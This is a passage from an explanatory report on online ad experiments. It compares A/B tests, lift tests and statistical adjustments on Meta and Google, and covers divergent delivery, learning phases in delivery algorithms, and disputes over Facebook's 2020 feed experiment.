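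Audiences in awareness tests were still unbalanced when the settings matched, and an advertiser would have had trouble noticing, because only 1.3% of differences in ordinary traits exceeded 0.2, compared with 5.7% of differences in the embedding.

Burtch and colleagues added two more filters. Each ad had to be a single still image that differed from the other ad's, and people had to see it no more than 1.037 times on average. Only three of the 612 tests qualified. About 5% of their p-values were below 0.05, and none of their standardized differences exceeded 0.2.

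The researchers also searched two years of older records and found 17 more tests that met the same conditions. They looked for large tests because Meta keeps only 1% of impressions from that far back. Again, about 5% of p-values fell below 0.05, but 2.8% of standardized differences exceeded 0.2, all of them in the embedding.

One of the researchers had run the last test for a separate study of fundraising for women's health companies. It compared five still-image ads over four days, showed them only in the Facebook news feed, optimized for reach and limited each person to one impression a week. Only the image differed. In a 1% sample of the test's 1.8 million impressions, the researchers found no sign of imbalance between any two ads.

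### The recommended settings and the age and gender check

From these results come the following recommendations for an advertiser who wants to compare content alone:

- Optimize every ad for reach.
- Give every ad the same audience, budget, bid strategy and schedule.
- Choose placements by hand, and use the same ones for every ad. With automatic placement, Meta decides whether an ad appears on Facebook, on Instagram or elsewhere, and each has different users.
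- Change only the ad's content.

The most balanced tests also used still images and showed each person an ad about once. Videos produce more engagement data, which can influence delivery even in an awareness campaign. Repeated showings give the system more chances to deliver the ads differently, for instance by spending one ad's budget in the morning and another's at night.

Afterward, the advertiser should run a t-test on gender and on each age group. A t-statistic is the gap between two groups divided by the gap's typical random error. If 5,000 people saw each of the landscaper's ads, and women made up 52% of one audience and 50% of the other, the random error would be about 1 percentage point and the t-statistic would be 2. Burtch and colleagues advise that no t-statistic should exceed 1.5. In the 612 awareness tests, once the largest t-statistic for a visible trait passed that level,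 hidden traits began to differ more than chance would explain.

This test is strict. It checks gender and six age groups and counts differences in either direction, so the largest of the seven t-statistics would exceed 1.5 more than half the time even if delivery were perfectly random. The researchers also set the threshold using a 10% sample of impressions, and the same imbalance would give a t-statistic about three times as large in an advertiser's full data. So failing the check is weak evidence of a problem, and passing it is only somewhat reassuring.

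### How much 21 tests can establish

The evidence for the settings comes from three tests, 17 older tests and the five-ad study. Finding no imbalance means little unless the test could have detected one. The five-ad study was fairly well equipped to do so, with about 18,000 impressions, or 3,600 per ad. It would almost certainly have detected a gender gap like the one between Detroit's career ads, but it would probably have missed a gap of 2 percentage points.

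The 17 older tests are weaker evidence. If every ad had 1,000 sampled impressions, chance would almost never produce a standardized difference above 0.2, yet 2.8% of the differences were that large. Either some of those differences are real, or some samples had only a few hundred impressions, too few to rule out moderate imbalance.

Pooling the p-values is good at finding small gaps spread over many features, but it too can miss a gap in just one. If one embedding dimension out of 72 differed by 0.15 standard deviations, the pooled p-values would still look random and the gap would fall under the 0.2 threshold. That dimension could matter more than the other 71 if it predicted who buys.

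The filters also compare different tests run by different advertisers; nobody ran the same pair of ads both ways. The low frequency in the 20 archival tests is partly a result of delivery, since an advertiser can request a low frequency but not fully control it. And because Burtch and colleagues added the image and frequency filters together, their results don't show which of the two mattered.

The ads in the balanced tests evidently differed enough to change how people behaved, since one of the three tests and eight of the 17 found significant differences in click rates. The balance therefore can't be explained by the ads being nearly the same.

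### The dispute over whether settings can work

Braun and Schwartz, whose paper came out before these results, argue that an advertiser can't stop relevance from affecting delivery, even during a test. Burtch and colleagues reply that careful settings can reduce its effect. Neither side thinks any setting guarantees balanced audiences, and Burtch and colleagues advise readers to treat even a well-configured A/B test as one piece of evidence among several.

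They differ on how much room the reach objective leaves for prediction. The objective removes the incentive to look for likely buyers, but Meta's auction also counts predicted ad quality, which can still differ by person and by ad. The transparent pictures apparently ran with this objective in 2019, and the gap between 58% and 44% men amounts to 0.28 standard deviations. Those ads ran on an older system and were not part of a matched A/B test. Still, that gap and the 612 awareness tests together suggest that the reach objective alone is not enough to balance the audiences.

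Orazi and Johnston had earlier proposed a similar set of precautions, in 2020, and reported two A/B tests that used them. The researcher Dean Eckles pointed out in a 2022 online comment that the ads in those tests had reached different mixes of ages and genders, and Braun and Schwartz later made the same point. Burtch and colleagues agree that there was an imbalance and suggest that automatic placement contributed to it.

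That is plausible but untested, because Burtch and colleagues didn't compare automatic with manual placement. They report in their appendix that they couldn't check placement or schedule in the archival tests, so some of the 20 that looked balanced may also have used automatic placement. Only the five-ad study is known to have followed every recommendation.

The Marketing Science Institute (MSI), a research organization, reissued the paper in December 2025 with a summary that repeats the claim that advertisers can mitigate divergent delivery. Four of the five authors were listed as speakers for a webinar in May 2026. *Meta Ad Testing Demystified* (2026), MSI's description of the webinar, calls divergent delivery "both informative and misleading", which is slightly less favorable than the paper's statement that it "is not a problem in itself".

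### The settings in use

*The Influence of the Vocal Few*, the field experiment on comments beneath social media ads, shows the advice in practice. In spring 2025 the researchers ran 72 ads for about a million Facebook users in 18 groups of ZIP codes. Within each group, Meta's tool randomly assigned people to see a post with no comments, supportive comments, opposing comments or one of each. The ads had equal budgets, started together and were optimized for reach. The researchers asked for one impression per person and got an average of 1.12, above the limit Burtch and colleagues used as a filter.

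As a precaution of their own, they also kept paying for each ad until it had reached nearly everyone eligible, at least 95% of the potential audience by their estimate. This limits imbalance on every trait, observed or not, because the algorithm can leave out very few people. If half the eligible people are women, an ad that reaches 95% of them all can have at most 52.6% women among its viewers, even if everyone it missed was a man. An ad that reaches only 20% could be shown entirely to women.

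Opposing comments raised link clicks by 15% compared with no comments. By the same arithmetic, if half the audience clicked twice as often as the rest, the most lopsided delivery possible at 95% coverage would create a false difference of less than 4%. The false difference could be larger if the frequent clickers were a rare group, because they could make up much of the 5% not reached. The limit also depends on Meta's estimates of audience size, which are rough, since the average ad reached slightly more people than the upper estimate.

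The researchers checked balance on gender, age and delivery measures such as cost, but they had no access to the embedding. Men made up between 52.2% and 52.5% of viewers in all four conditions. The ads were also an easy case, because they had the same picture and headline and differed only in the comments and the comment counter. The landscaper's two ads would have different pictures, and the picture was the part of an ad that affected delivery most in 2019.

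An advertiser who saturates an audience with ads optimized for reach pays to show them to many people who will ignore them. Only 0.24% of the people in this experiment clicked the link, and each condition needed about 263,000 viewers to measure differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point. A local landscaper who counts requests for quotes, which are rarer than clicks, might not have enough homeowners in the area to measure a difference.

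### Imbalance is not the same as error

Burtch and colleagues measured how much the viewers of two ads differ, but not how far those differences moved the reported gap between the ads or how often they changed the winner. Braun and Schwartz calculated such errors for simulated users. We can't work out the size of the error in real tests from the imbalance alone, because it also depends on how strongly the unbalanced traits predict buying.

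Meta could measure the error directly by splitting one audience at random and running the same pair of ads in both halves, with ordinary settings in one half and near-complete coverage in the other. The difference between the two results, averaged over enough pairs of ads, would show how much the choice of viewers contributes to the result of a typical A/B test.

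## Which question each kind of ad test answers

Whether unequal audiences matter depends on what the advertiser wants to know. If the landscaper only wants to choose an ad for the same platform, the platform's choice of viewers is part of what she is buying, and a test should include it. If she wants to know which message homeowners prefer, the test has to exclude the effect of that choice. She may also want to know how many inquiries an ad adds to those that would have come anyway.

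Suppose she spends $2,400 on each ad and 10,000 people see each one. These figures are invented and leave out random variation. The platform credits an ad with every inquiry from the people who saw it.

| | Beauty ad | Water ad |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiries credited to the ad | 60 | 80 |
| Inquiries its viewers would have made anyway | 10 | 45 |
| Inquiries the ad added | 50 | 35 |
| Cost per credited inquiry | $40 | $30 |
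| Cost per added inquiry | $48 | $69 |

An A/B test would count the inquiries credited to each ad, and the water ad would win. But many of its viewers were nature lovers already looking for someone to plant a native garden. Only a lift test would show that the beauty ad added more inquiries at a lower cost. Neither test shows which message is better.

### Credited responses in an A/B test

Attribution means crediting a response to an ad. A common rule, last-click attribution, credits a purchase to the last ad the buyer clicked, if the click came within a set period, such as seven days. The rule can't separate buyers whom the ad persuaded from those who had already decided to buy, and it misses anyone who saw the ad, didn't click, and bought later because of it.

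Meta's A/B tests count only attributed responses and rank the ads by cost per response. In an example from Burtch and colleagues, one ad gets 20 conversions for $250 ($12.50 each), and the other gets 30 for $180 ($6 each). To account for chance, Meta simulates the test many times. It picks the ad that wins the most simulations and reports the share of simulations that ad won as the confidence in the result.

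High confidence means luck is unlikely to explain the difference in cost. The difference could still come from the ad's content, what its viewers already planned to do, or a lower price for reaching them.

### How a lift test builds its control group

A lift test drops the crediting rule and instead compares a test group with a randomly chosen control group, from which the platform withholds the ad. In the Facebook experiments used in *Close Enough?*, a study of statistical adjustment by Gordon, Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer, the median control group was 10% of users.

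The people who see an ad are a selected group, so a fair comparison needs control users whom the platform would have selected in the same way. Meta achieves this by running both groups through the same delivery process until the last moment:

1. A control user scrolls toward an ad slot, and the landscaper's ad enters the auction with its usual bid and predictions.
2. If the ad wins, the system removes it just before display.
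3. The user sees the runner-up, the ad that would have appeared if the landscaper had not been advertising.

Any skew in the algorithm's selection affects both groups alike. Meta then compares the people in each group for whom the ad entered at least one auction, whether or not it won, and counts all their conversions, with or without a click.

Suppose 50,000 homeowners in each group meet that condition. The control group makes 100 inquiries and the beauty ad's test group makes 150, a difference of 50 inquiries, or 0.1% of the group. Only 10,000 of the test group saw the ad. Since an unseen ad can't affect anyone, those viewers must account for the whole difference:

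*effect per viewer = difference between the whole groups ÷ share of the test group who saw the ad = 0.1% ÷ 20% = 0.5%*

That is 5 added inquiries per thousand viewers, or the 50 in the table. Statisticians call the comparison of whole groups an intent-to-treat estimate and call the figure for viewers the average effect on the treated.

Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer published this idea in 2017 under the name ghost ads. In Google's version, as Gordon and Moakler describe it, a simulated auction predicts which control users would have seen the ad, and Google compares them with the test users who did see it. This leaves out the 40,000 homeowners in each group whom the ad would never have reached and whose inquiries only add noise. But unlike Meta's comparison, which relies only on the random split, Google's also relies on accurate predictions.

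Facebook doesn't charge for lift tests. It covers the difference in price between the winning ad and the runner-up, which is small because so many advertisers compete. The advertiser loses any sales the withheld ads would have produced. Gordon and Moakler note that some companies skip the control group to reach as many people as possible.

The result of a lift test applies to one campaign, the people it reached and the period in which it ran. Even a well-designed test can be reported incorrectly. In November 2020, Facebook disclosed that it had given advertisers wrong conversion figures for about a year because of a bug in its experimentation platform.

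### Why a public-service ad is a poor control

In an older design, the control group sees a placebo, usually a public-service announcement. The landscaper might compare people who saw her ad with people who saw an appeal for blood donors, reasonably assuming that the appeal does not affect demand for gardens.

Braun and Schwartz explain that the platform treats the appeal like any other ad and looks for people likely to respond to it. If those people have little interest in gardens, the landscaper's ad will seem to add inquiries even if it persuades nobody. The two placebo ads in the Detroit recruiting experiment reached different mixes of men and women, so even the choice of placebo would have changed who was in the control group.

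A placebo test also compares the ad with the wrong alternative. Without the landscaper's ad, her prospects would see whichever ad came second in the auction, perhaps a rival landscaper's. Control users in a lift test see that second ad.

### Why two lift tests don't compare two messages

Since each lift test is valid, an advertiser might run one for each ad and treat the difference as the effect of the message. The beauty ad added 50 inquiries and the water ad 35. But these are effects on different people. To compare the messages, the landscaper would have to know how many inquiries the water ad would have added among the people who saw the beauty ad. The gap between the two lifts has two parts:

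*gap in lift = (beauty ad's effect − water ad's effect, both on the beauty ad's viewers) + (water ad's effect on the beauty ad's viewers − its effect on its own viewers)*

If the water ad would have added 60 inquiries among the beauty ad's viewers, the gap of 15 is (50 − 60) + (60 − 35), and water is the better message for those people. If it would have added only 20, the gap is (50 − 20) + (20 − 35), and beauty is better for them. The two lift tests would give the same results in both cases. Braun and Schwartz's Words and Numbers examples have the same ambiguity.

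Lift tests can, however, show which campaign to run. The homeowners eligible for each ad are random samples of one audience, so the landscaper can compare all 150 inquiries from the beauty ad's test group with all 135 from the water ad's. The difference of 15 estimates the effect of running one campaign instead of the other, including the platform's delivery, though with numbers this small it could easily be luck. She doesn't need the control groups for this comparison. Meta's A/B test also splits the audience randomly, but it counts only credited responses, so its results don't allow the same comparison.

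### Replacing the control group with statistics

Advertisers lose sales when they withhold ads from a control group, so they would like to estimate lift from ordinary campaigns by comparing people who saw an ad with similar people who didn't. The purchase figures cited earlier from *Close Enough?* show that this can fail badly. Across the full study's 1,673 combinations of a Facebook experiment and an outcome, the typical estimates were far too high at every step toward a purchase.

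Lift here is a percentage. An ad that raises its viewers' purchases from 100 to 105 has a lift of 5%.

| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Machine-learning estimate | Matching estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The machine-learning estimate differed from the experimental result by more than chance would explain in 75% of cases, and the matching estimate did so in 89%. Both methods usually came closer to the experimental result than a raw comparison of people who saw the ad with people who didn't. But the machine-learning method removed at least four-fifths of the error in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the type of outcome.

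Gordon and Moakler blame the errors more on the data than on the methods, because the platform doesn't keep a full record of the predictions behind each auction. Storing every auction would take a large investment that they doubt a company could justify. The errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, but they were large for both.

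*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) treats each experiment as one example of how a campaign's ordinary statistics relate to its true effect, instead of finding a match for each user. A model learns this relationship and uses it to predict the effects of campaigns that had no control group. The statistics include last-click conversions, which are a biased measure of an ad's effect but can still help predict it.

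The April 2026 version of the paper uses 2,226 experiment-outcome pairs from 839 Meta experiments in 2019 and 2020. The model predicts how many conversions a campaign adds per dollar. Its predictions accounted for 88% of the variation among campaigns not used to fit it, compared with 19% for unadjusted last-click counts.

The gap in decisions was smaller. When the researchers set a threshold for a successful campaign, the model disagreed with the experiment for 8% to 12% of campaigns, and last-click counts disagreed with it for 12% to 20%. Last-click counts overstated the effect by a third on average, but ranked campaigns in nearly the right order. The ranking result is somewhat reassuring for advertisers who rely on credited responses, though the effects of two ads in one test are likely to differ much less than those of campaigns from different companies.

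The model still has to be retrained regularly on new experiments. When Gordon and colleagues trained it on 2019 campaigns and tested it on 2020 campaigns, it explained 60% of the variation, compared with 81% for a model trained on 2020 campaigns. A model trained only on larger advertisers explained 30% of the variation for small ones, though the sample had just 55 cases. Every experiment had at least a million people in its test group, so the training data include nothing close to a local landscaper's campaign.

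Amazon uses a version of the method in its advertising business, and Meta developed a similar one independently. Both estimate the effect of showing an ad compared with showing no ad. Comparing the predicted lifts of two ads would raise the same problem as comparing measured lifts, because the ads would still reach different viewers.

### The dispute over what A/B tests are for

Burtch and colleagues argue that divergent delivery "is not a design flaw", because an advertiser who launches the winning ad will launch it with targeting, and a test without targeting would predict the wrong result. In their view, critics have confused measuring the effect of content with measuring the performance of a whole campaign.

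Braun and Schwartz largely accept this. They advise someone choosing an ad for the same platform, under the same conditions and settings, to "Carry on using available A-B testing tools", provided the algorithm does not change between test and launch. But they reject using the result as evidence about content, for example to design a brand or a television commercial.

The two teams differ more over how often advertisers make that mistake. Burtch and colleagues say that advertisers typically want to know the combined effect and that mainly academics want to isolate the effect of content. Braun and Schwartz describe a Fortune 500 company that tests creative ideas in online A/B tests because randomized television experiments are too difficult, then applies the results to other channels. A former researcher at a major platform told them that its sales staff often met advertisers who used test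 results this way. These anecdotes show that the mistake happens, but we would need a survey of advertisers to know how common it is.

Platforms could reduce the confusion by describing their tools more plainly. Braun and Schwartz argue that platforms give advertisers false confidence by not stating that the tests aren't truly randomized, according to *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), the American Marketing Association's summary of their research for marketers. A more exact warning would be that the platform randomizes which users can see each ad, then chooses which of those users actually see it. Braun and Schwartz want analysts to include a similar warning when they report results to managers.

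An A/B test doesn't establish which campaign adds more conversions, as Burtch and colleagues acknowledge, so they go too far when they call its result "precisely the information an advertiser needs to make decisions". In the landscaper's table, the A/B winner adds fewer inquiries for the same money. Even an advertiser who is happy to let the algorithm choose the viewers therefore has a reason to prefer a lift test of each ad, which Meta offers as a single test with several arms.

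### Why platforms don't switch targeting off

Platforms would lose conversions in a balanced test. Braun and Schwartz suggest that platforms also have a motive to avoid such tests because they sell access to users and targeting as one package. A test with targeting switched off would let advertisers measure what the targeting is worth and compare it with a competitor's.

It would also be hard to build, because almost every stage of delivery uses predictions about users. An insider at a major platform recalled being told that disabling divergent delivery in A/B tests would take "two to three years of engineering work". That estimate is secondhand and comes from an unnamed person, but it is consistent with how widely delivery uses these predictions.

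However, a balanced test might not require switching targeting off. In a lift test, the system already replaces the winning ad at the last moment. In principle, it could also replace the beauty ad with the water ad for a random half of the people for whom the beauty ad wins. Everyone in the comparison would then have been selected for the beauty ad, and the difference in responses between the two halves would come from the content.

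The result would apply only to the beauty ad's prospects, so the landscaper would want a second test that started from the water ad. Braun and Schwartz point out that some businesses would welcome a balanced test on people the algorithm had picked, since those people may resemble their real customers more than a broadly defined audience does. The platform would still have a commercial objection, because it would lose money by showing some people an ad it had not chosen for them.

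### How researchers have reported these tests

Academic researchers usually want to test a theory about how people respond to a message, and platform tools let them do so with real consumers at low cost. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 published studies that used these tools. Most of the studies were wrongly described as randomized experiments, and most of their findings were presented as causal. The frequency of this practice had changed little over time. The problem probably extends beyond Google and Facebook, because the researchers say other large platforms such as TikTok work in similar ways, according to UBC Sauder, a Canadian business school that publicized the review.

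Braun and Schwartz name several such papers published in the *Journal of Marketing*, where their own critique also appeared, and say that the researchers were following the best advice of the time. An unsupported causal claim may still be true, but finding out requires a new test with a design that controls exposure.

Dipayan Biswas, Annika Abell and Roger Chacko argued in a 2023 paper that rounded shapes in online ads and web pages attract more clicks than shapes with sharp corners. One of their studies compared ads on Google Ads. They stated that Google had not randomly assigned consumers to the ads, but presented the study as a field experiment.

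Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, do not treat that study as evidence of cause and effect. They also noticed that the curved ads received 65,495 impressions and the angular ones 83,331, although the design called for an even split. That gap is too large for a random split. On an ordinary website, it would mean that the random assignment or the record-keeping had failed, but on an ad platform it can also arise because auctions decide how often each ad appears.

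### Randomizing outside the ad system

The same 2023 paper included a true experiment on a company's website. A website can show each visitor a randomly assigned version, so assignment and exposure are the same. About 32 of 445 visits with square buttons led to a click on the contact button, compared with about 53 of 474 visits with rounded buttons. The click rate was 55% higher with rounded buttons (p = 0.037).

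Kohavi and colleagues doubted the result because changes like this rarely move click rates by more than 2% or 3%. They repeated the comparison on three large websites, one for the SeaWorld park in Orlando and two for shops owned by the Norwegian retailer Coop.

| Website | Users | Click rate, square | Click rate, round | Relative increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million | 47.13% | 47.21% | 0.16% | 0.20 |
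| Obs-BYGG (home improvement) | 2.3 million | 5.43% | 5.45% | 0.29% | 0.60 |
| Obs (general goods) | 2.0 million | 10.07% | 10.14% | 0.73% | 0.09 |

Combining the three gives an increase of 0.21%, which could still be chance (p = 0.08). The original website experiment was validly randomized but too small. In a small test, only an unusually large difference can reach statistical significance, so significant results tend to be exaggerated. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if the true increase were 2%, a significant increase in a test that small would overstate it by a factor of about 28 on average.

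The replications also have limits. They used different buttons from the original, and the Coop sites normally have round buttons, so the square ones were the novelty there. Even with 7 million users, the tests were too small to detect an effect of 0.21% reliably. The companies didn't allow the researchers to publish the raw data. All three replications tested buttons on web pages, among people who had already chosen to visit. They make a large effect of rounded corners on websites very unlikely, but neither they nor the Google Ads study can show whether rounded shapes help an ad in a social media feed.

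Running a test on one's own site doesn't guarantee correct randomization. Kohavi and colleagues describe a Wikimedia Foundation experiment in which rounding the corners of a donation box appeared to have an effect of −15%. The cause was a bug that made the rounded group's share of the data drift between 50% and 100%, when it should have stayed at 50%. Unlike an ad platform's customer, a website's owner can look for such faults and fix them.

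The landscaper could send everyone who clicks on one neutral ad to her own site, and have the site randomly present her gardens as beautiful or as water-saving. The number of visitors she needs follows from a rule that Kohavi and colleagues use for a test with an 80% chance of detecting a given difference:

*visitors per version ≈ 16 × variance of the response ÷ (difference to detect)²*

If 2% of visitors normally inquire, detecting a rise to 4% takes about 800 visitors per version, but detecting a rise to 2.4% takes nearly 20,000. A small business can therefore detect only large differences this way. The test would also leave out everyone who scrolled past the ad, including people who might have stopped for one of the messages.

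Geographic tests assign whole areas at random. The landscaper could run the beauty ad in half the ZIP codes around Houston and the water ad in the other half, then count every inquiry by home address without tracing each one to an ad. But if a platform delivers the ads, it still chooses who sees them within each area, so the test compares campaigns rather than messages. She would also have only a few dozen areas to compare, and one wealthy neighborhood could skew the result. Mailing one of two postcard designs to each household at random would avoid both problems, and she plans to use the winning message offline anyway.

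Researchers can study a platform's own feed without its cooperation by recruiting volunteers to install a browser extension. The extension reorders or removes posts and ads after the platform has sent them, so the researchers control what each volunteer sees. The participants are people willing to install the extension, usually on a desktop computer, and an extension that only rearranges the feed can show only ads that the platform has already picked for each person.

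## How the delivery system changes while a test runs

Real delivery systems keep learning from the responses they collect, and engineers modify them, but the examples so far treated a platform's targeting as fixed throughout a test. The landscaper's two-week test may run under different targeting rules in its second week than in its first, and the campaign that follows may run under different rules again.

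### Four sources of change

When the landscaper asks the platform to optimize for inquiries, the system favors homeowners who, according to a trained model, are likely to make an inquiry that the platform can credit to her ad. That prediction is the system's learned objective, meaning what it in fact pursues, as distinct from the goal the landscaper has in mind. Delivery can move, or miss her goal, for four reasons:

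- The model's estimates of a fixed target improve. It predicts credited inquiries better after 50 of them than after five.
- The predicted target differs from the advertiser's goal. The model predicts credited inquiries, while the landscaper wants inquiries that would not have come without the ad.
- Engineers retrain the model on a different target or replace it.
- The users change. A drought makes homeowners keener to save water, or people tire of an ad they have seen ten times.

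Drift of the learned objective is a change over time in what a system optimizes for, as engineers or automatic updates retrain or modify it. Improving the model's estimates and replacing the model both count, because both change the predictions that decide delivery. A constant gap between the inquiries credited to ads and the inquiries the ads added does not count. A change in users' behavior counts only once the model has learned from it. Drift doesn't imply intent, and it can be an improvement, as when better estimates move the model closer to the target the advertiser selected.

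That can still take it further from what the advertiser wants. Of the water ad's 80 credited inquiries in the earlier table of credited and added inquiries, 45 came from people who would have inquired anyway. More data would help a model find such people, so credited inquiries could rise while added inquiries fell. Meta leaves this choice of target to the advertiser. It wrote in its guide for the 2026 holiday season, "The attribution setting is how you agree to be judged" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta says advertisers should let campaigns gather data*).

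Measuring drift directly requires scoring the same users and ads with versions of the model from two different dates and comparing the predictions. Outsiders can't do this, so they infer a change in the model from changes in delivery or results, which new users, rival bids or luck could also cause.

### The learning phase

Platforms warn advertisers that delivery is unstable at the start. TikTok defines the learning phase as the opening period of delivery, when its system explores new customers to find the most suitable audience. In its example, an advertiser who bids $10 per app install may pay from $5 to $30 for each one until the ad has produced 50 installs, after which the cost settles. An ad group with fewer than 20 conversions in its first ten days will probably never complete the learning phase.

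Google's *Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it* gives a similar figure for automated bidding, which can take up to about 50 conversions or three conversion cycles to learn. A conversion cycle is the time from a click to a conversion. Meta's developer page *Ad Campaign Learning Stage Info* lists a "dynamic" threshold but no number. Jon Loomer, who blogs about Meta advertising, puts the usual requirement at 50 conversions in seven days, and reported in 2024 that some advertisers saw a target of 10 in three days.

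An edit can restart a campaign's learning phase. Google restarts it when an advertiser creates or reactivates a bidding strategy, changes a setting, or adds or removes campaigns, ad groups or keywords. Meta restarts it after any "significant" edit but doesn't define the word exactly. Raising a budget from $100 to $101 probably wouldn't count, according to an example from Facebook that Jon Loomer repeats. TikTok advises advertisers not to lower the bid or budget, delete ad content or narrow the audience during the phase.

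The "learning" label is only a rough guide to what the model is doing. Google's algorithms continue to learn after the label disappears, and some changes never trigger it. Google's *About bid strategy learning in Search Ads 360* warns that a new conversion goal or a small change of target may shift performance without changing the status. The label can also overstate how much the system has to relearn. Smartly, an advertising software company, explains that Meta stores what it has learned for the account and campaign as well as for each ad, so an edit to one ad doesn't erase everything.

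For a small advertiser, the learning phase can take up most of a test. Suppose the phase ends at 50 credited inquiries and the cost per inquiry stays level. The landscaper's beauty ad, at $40 per inquiry, would spend $2,000 of its $2,400 budget before reaching 50, and the water ad, at $30, would spend $1,500. Most of the test would then take place before delivery had settled, and part of it would compare a settled campaign with an unsettled one. Discarding the early results wouldn't fully solve this, because the system has already used them to choose the later viewers.

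### How early luck can change the winner

Suppose the landscaper's audience consists of nature lovers and decor enthusiasts, and both groups click more often on the beauty ad than on the water ad. The click rates are 6% and 5% for nature lovers, and 4% and 3% for decor enthusiasts. The system shows each ad to 100 people from each group, then gives that ad's remaining 1,800 showings to whichever group clicked on it more.

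| | Early clicks from nature lovers | Early clicks from decor enthusiasts | Who gets the other 1,800 showings | Expected later clicks | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty ad, typical start | 6 | 4 | Nature lovers | 108 | 118 |
| Beauty ad, unlucky start | 4 | 5 | Decor enthusiasts | 72 | 81 |
| Water ad, typical start | 5 | 3 | Nature lovers | 90 | 98 |

With a typical start, the beauty ad beats the water ad by 118 clicks to 98. But if two fewer nature lovers and one more decor enthusiast happen to click on the beauty ad early, it loses by 98 clicks to 81. With these click rates, the system would send the beauty ad to decor enthusiasts and the water ad to nature lovers in about one test in seven.

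A larger test would make the wrong answer look more certain. With 20,000 showings per ad and the same unlucky start, the water ad would lead by about 998 clicks to 801, which would look conclusive on a standard significance test. The significance test takes each ad's viewers as fixed and doesn't account for how easily the system could have picked others.

Real systems would correct many such mistakes because they keep trying other audiences and use data from other ads. But early luck can change which ad wins when the same test runs again, unlike the stable preferences in the Poets and Quants examples. If both ads' results feed one shared model, the beauty ad's bad luck could also change who sees the water ad. Assigning users according to earlier results can bias ordinary averages even when all users are alike.

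### Real-time learning in search advertising

A field experiment on Google suggests that delivery systems act on very little data. For *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) ran 865 campaigns for six weeks in 2019. Each campaign showed the same ad for federal government jobs to people who searched for one particular full name. Half of the first names were typical of Black Americans and half of white Americans.

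| At the end of six weeks | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns still eligible to appear | 22% | 11% |
| Average click rate | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| Average impressions per campaign | 13 | 88 |
| Campaigns with a quality score | 74% | 95% |

Searchers were about equally likely to click in both groups, so clicks can't explain why twice as many Black-name campaigns stayed eligible. Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation is that people search less often for any one of the Black names, so Google took longer to collect enough data to score those campaigns. Every campaign it did score got a low rating. Among names with about 550 searches a month, the gap in eligibility was 3 percentage points and no longer statistically significant.

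Some of the original gap came from campaigns that had never appeared, 108 for Black names and 16 for white names. Without these, the gap was smaller but in the same direction, with 19% of Black-name campaigns and 11% of white-name campaigns still eligible.

On this account, Google's target stayed fixed and only its estimates improved, but the result still depended on when it was measured. On the first day, Google would have had no reason to treat the two groups differently, and with enough time it would presumably have given nearly all the campaigns a low score. The six-week mark happened to fall between those two points. An A/B test has the same weakness when one ad collects data faster than the other.

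In a second study, Lambrecht and Tucker advertised information on employment discrimination to people who searched for "discrimination" together with a religious group. After one day, Google had given low quality scores to the campaigns for "jewish" (one click from 18 impressions) and "muslim" (no clicks from 20). Nine campaigns for other faiths had at most two impressions each and no low score. Even if 5% of searchers would click on an ad, 20 impressions would produce no clicks more than a third of the time. However, Google's score also reflects the landing page and how well the ad matches the search, so clicks may not have determined these scores.

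Learning is inferred here because Lambrecht and Tucker had only the figures that Google gives advertisers, which don't include the model's predictions or how they changed from day to day.

### The dispute over Facebook's feed in 2020

A company can also deliberately change its system during an experiment. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly gave some consenting Facebook users a feed with the newest posts first, while the others kept Facebook's usual ranking. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, a period that included the US election. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed.

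But Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranking around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that these changes altered the experiment's control condition. Using a separate Facebook dataset, they found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy news was about 24% lower from November 3, 2020 to March 8, 2021 than in the surrounding months. They conclude that the changes may explain a considerable part of the 40.9%.

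A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes explain only part of the difference between the feeds. November 3 fell 40 days into the 91-day experiment. If the changes cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% for the remaining 51 days and left the chronological feed alone, then without them the ranked feed would still have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. If the changes were in place for all 91 days, the ranked feed would have shown about 22% less without them.

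The calculation is inconclusive because the two teams measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues counted views of links to news outlets with poor factual ratings, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with two or more reports against them. The cause of the measured drop is inferred from its timing, but the public doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. A surge of election misinformation may also have affected the figures.

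Guess and colleagues replied that their results compared the chronological feed with the ranking in use at the time, and that their overall conclusions stood. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta said it had been forthcoming about the changes. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a preprint on industry control of social media research, criticizes the original publications because none explicitly mentioned the changes.

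Random assignment made the comparison fair for the rankings that ran, but it couldn't make a mix of normal and emergency rankings representative of Facebook's usual one. Guess and colleagues could learn more by splitting their data at the dates when the rankings changed, though the two periods would also differ because of the election.

### A 22-day test for drift

Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, checked whether an adaptive system's performance changed over time. They studied a large Android app store in Asia, where the system decides how many ads, from one to six, to place above each set of search results. For each search term, it uses the previous three days of data to pick the number with the highest score:

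*score = apps installed per search + 0.01 × ad revenue per search*

The system served 90% of users. The other 10% stayed in groups that always saw a fixed number of ads, which gave the researchers a steady comparison. From December 8 to 29, 2023, they modeled each day's results as follows:

*adaptive system's total = a × total from the one-ad group + b × day*

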